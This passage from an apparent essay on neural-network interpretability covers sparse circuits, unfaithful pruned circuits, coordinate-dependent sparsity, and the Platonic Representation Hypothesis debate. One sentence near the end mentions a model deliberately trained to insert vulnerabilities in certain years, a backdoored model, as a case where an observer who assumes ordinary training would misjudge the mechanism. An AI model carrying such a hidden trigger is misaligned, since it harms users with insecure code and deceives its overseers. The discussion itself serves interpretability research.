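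For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, researchers removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss on the task low. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

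Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list incorrectly, and the model did so. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Their account of the mechanism let Gao and colleagues predict a failure that the original test prompts would not have revealed.

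At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. To match a dense model's capability, a sparse one needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones. Some units in their circuits still served several purposes.

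In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model write a rule for when this affected the network's predictions, and tested the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. Such a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it does. Sparse training evidently makes weights easier to interpret, though most of the sampled weights in the sparse models still failed the test.

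A small circuit may also misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori also applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit for the corresponding sensible task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes.

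In another experiment, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people. The two people had different genders in every pruning prompt, so a circuit could succeed on them either by using the first person's gender or by reversing the second's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different seeds and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. When both people had the same gender, many of these circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. Because the pruning favoured small circuits, it often selected the procedure the model didn't use. Drori attributes this to the pruning method and doesn't conclude that sparse training itself is misguided.

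### Sparse in which coordinates?

Whether a function is sparse depends on the coordinates used to write it. The expression x₁x₂ has one term, but written using the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference t = x₁ − x₂, it becomes (s² − t²)/4, which has two. With many variables, a change of coordinates can turn a few terms into thousands. Lee and Kondor prove that low rank, unlike sparsity, is preserved under such changes. In this example, both forms are a single product of two weighted sums, since (s² − t²)/4 = (s + t)(s − t)/4.

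A language model's scores determine its last hidden layer only up to an invertible linear map, so we can't tell from them whether few or many of that layer's units are active. We also can't tell from behaviour whether an ordinary attention head's weights are sparse, because offsetting changes to its query and key weights can make sparse weights dense without changing what the head computes.

The coordinates inside a layer of ReLU units are less arbitrary, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. Renumbering or rescaling the units never turns a zero weight into a non-zero one. Barez and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running list of values that a transformer's layers read from and add to, generally has no privileged basis.

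Dictionaries avoid part of this difficulty. If a hidden vector is a combination of three features, a linear change of coordinates changes the features' directions but not their number or strengths. However, the methods for finding and comparing dictionaries use lengths and angles, which also change. Suppose the first of the two units in the superposition example is scaled up by 10 and the next layer compensates. The second and third features then point along (−5, 0.87) and (−5, −0.87), and their cosine similarity rises from −0.5 to 0.94. By the 0.7 rule, they would now count as the same feature, even though the network's outputs haven't changed.

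### How typical trained weights are

Theorems about generic weights apply to random initial weights with probability one, but there are several signs that training moves the weights towards the exceptional settings that these theorems exclude.

The networks that learned modular addition are the clearest case, because each unit's input and output phases are linked in a way that random weights satisfy with probability zero. The network trained on addition modulo 23 was also redundant, with about 47 units for each possible frequency, where three squared units would be enough.

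Other networks contain parts that do little or nothing. Gao and colleagues report many dead units in their sparse models, and a network's outputs contain no information about the input weights of a unit that never becomes active. In the models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, removing a single weight changed the loss by anywhere from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, which was too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

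Low rank causes a similar problem, because the theorem that relates the last hidden layers of two models requires the hidden vectors to span all dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective rank of only about 60 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, and they suggest a link to earlier findings that attention outputs collapse into fewer dimensions. If the hidden vectors of a model of width 1,000 spanned only 900 dimensions, then with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the readout matrix could change in five million independent ways without changing any score. In a real model, the remaining directions are more likely to be weakly used than unused, so the scores would still determine those readout weights, but poorly.

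Random initialization and random batches of data prevent most exact coincidences, so trained weights that nobody forced to zero are probably still generic in the strict sense. But they may lie so close to exceptional weights that the theorem is of no practical use, as with the image whose corner pixel was 5.99 instead of 6. For example, two ReLU units with folds at 0 and 0.001 are formally distinct, but changing their output weights from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0 changes the network's output by at most 0.001.

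Exceptional objects can be harder or easier to identify than generic ones. Repeated parts can make an image ambiguous, while a one-dimensional signal whose entries are all equal is one of the few that are determined by their magnitudes. If trained weights are exceptional, the generic theorems don't establish whether they can be identified, just as the dimension bounds by Bendory and colleagues don't establish this for ordinary sparse signals.

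### Whether training narrows the candidates

Non-random weights arguably also make a network's mechanism easier to infer, because an observer has to consider only the weights that training would plausibly produce, not every set of weights that computes the same function.

For some ambiguities, this argument is provably right. Suppose we train the toy network, whose output for positive x is vwx, by gradient descent with very small steps. The change in w is proportional to v, and the change in v is proportional to w by the same factor, so w² − v² stays constant throughout training. If the network has to learn the slope 2 and starts from w = v = 0.1, it ends with both weights at about 1.41. If it starts from w = 1.8 and v = 0.49, where w² − v² is about 3, it ends near w = 2 and v = 1. The starting weights determine which point of the infinite fibre training reaches. Weight decay shrinks w² −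 v², so with weight decay, long training ends near w = v from almost any start. Zhao and colleagues survey other conserved quantities that come from symmetries of the weights.

Rescaling is a trivial ambiguity, however, and it matters more whether training also resolves the others. The best-known claim that it does is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a common model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

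Much of the evidence came from a score based on nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues listed the ten pictures that a vision model represents as most similar to it, and the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. They found that it was higher for better language models.

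In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more pictures to choose from. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 pictures to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. When a small collection has only one other car, both models may pick it, but in a large collection the vision model may pick a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. The overlap persisted when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models share broad categories but not finer structure. Agreement between two vision models or two language models remained high. The trend with language ability levelled off for recent models.

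In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that many other similarity measures give positive scores to unrelated representations, and that these scores grow with model width. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best-matching pair scores higher by chance. The researchers corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs of inputs many times and recording the resulting scores. After this correction, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. There was still agreement across models about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

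The dispute continued in late 2026. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that better language models still align more closely with vision models when the captions are clean and informative, but far less closely than models of the same kind align with each other. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and correcting for this changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that the training procedure and objective determine which standards of similarity independently trained models reliably meet.

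The agreement between models of the same kind is more relevant to inferring a mechanism from behaviour than the link between pictures and text, and it is evidence that training narrows the set of candidate mechanisms. But two models can agree about which inputs are similar and still compute their answers differently. The ten Pythia models with different seeds had the same architecture and training data, yet the number of attention heads needed to carry an answer ranged from one to five. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models share algorithms or patterns of computation, from strong universality, where their representations converge, and find better support for the weak form.

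Convergence under ordinary training also doesn't let an observer infer the mechanism of a model trained in an unusual way. A model deliberately trained to insert vulnerabilities in certain years has a mechanism that ordinary training doesn't produce. An observer who assumes its training was ordinary will choose the wrong explanation, just as one who wrongly assumes sparsity does.

### Differences in kind

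Some differences between the two problems aren't in the table. One helps the observer, who can choose the inputs freely and so needed very few queries to recover the weights of a single absolute-value unit.

This advantage is smaller for language models than for networks that take numbers as inputs. The algorithm that recovers a ReLU network's weights from its folds tests inputs along straight lines in the input space. A language model's users can send only whole tokens, so they can't send an input halfway between "cat" and "dog". With open weights, one can bypass the tokens and feed any list of numbers into the first layer.

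Researchers can also retrain the network from other seeds to see which parts of an explanation recur, or change the training so that the resulting network is easier to interpret, as Gao and colleagues did. But findings about a model trained for study may not apply to the one in use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with translators to and from a dense model's hidden values. Changing the sparse model's record of whether a string began with a single or double quotation mark then also changed the dense model's prediction of the closing mark, but they describe these results as preliminary.

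The observer's largest advantage is that no data are missing when the weights are open. But the tiny XOR networks showed that, even with complete access, more than one account of what a network does may fit.

The observer then has to find a description of the network instead of a vector, which is harder. In phase retrieval, the candidates are lists of numbers, and everyone agrees on when two of them are the same. There is no agreed list of possible descriptions of a network. Researchers must judge how much detail a description may leave out and which differences between descriptions are trivial, and they can't state a uniqueness theorem until they have settled both questions. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present the features from a sparse autoencoder as one valid approximation rather than as the true features.

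Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how much work can remain when every weight is known. The researchers rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, learned features and possible outputs. All these connections pass through only 256 dimensions, so many are side effects of sharing the space. For example, after the token "IN", as in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest direct weight favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

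Deleting the 70 per cent of direct weights with the least effect on the outputs raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, so most of the connections are dispensable. But about 100 million weights remain. Even among the most effective of these, the weights that help the model outnumber its original parameters. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would give a shorter description.
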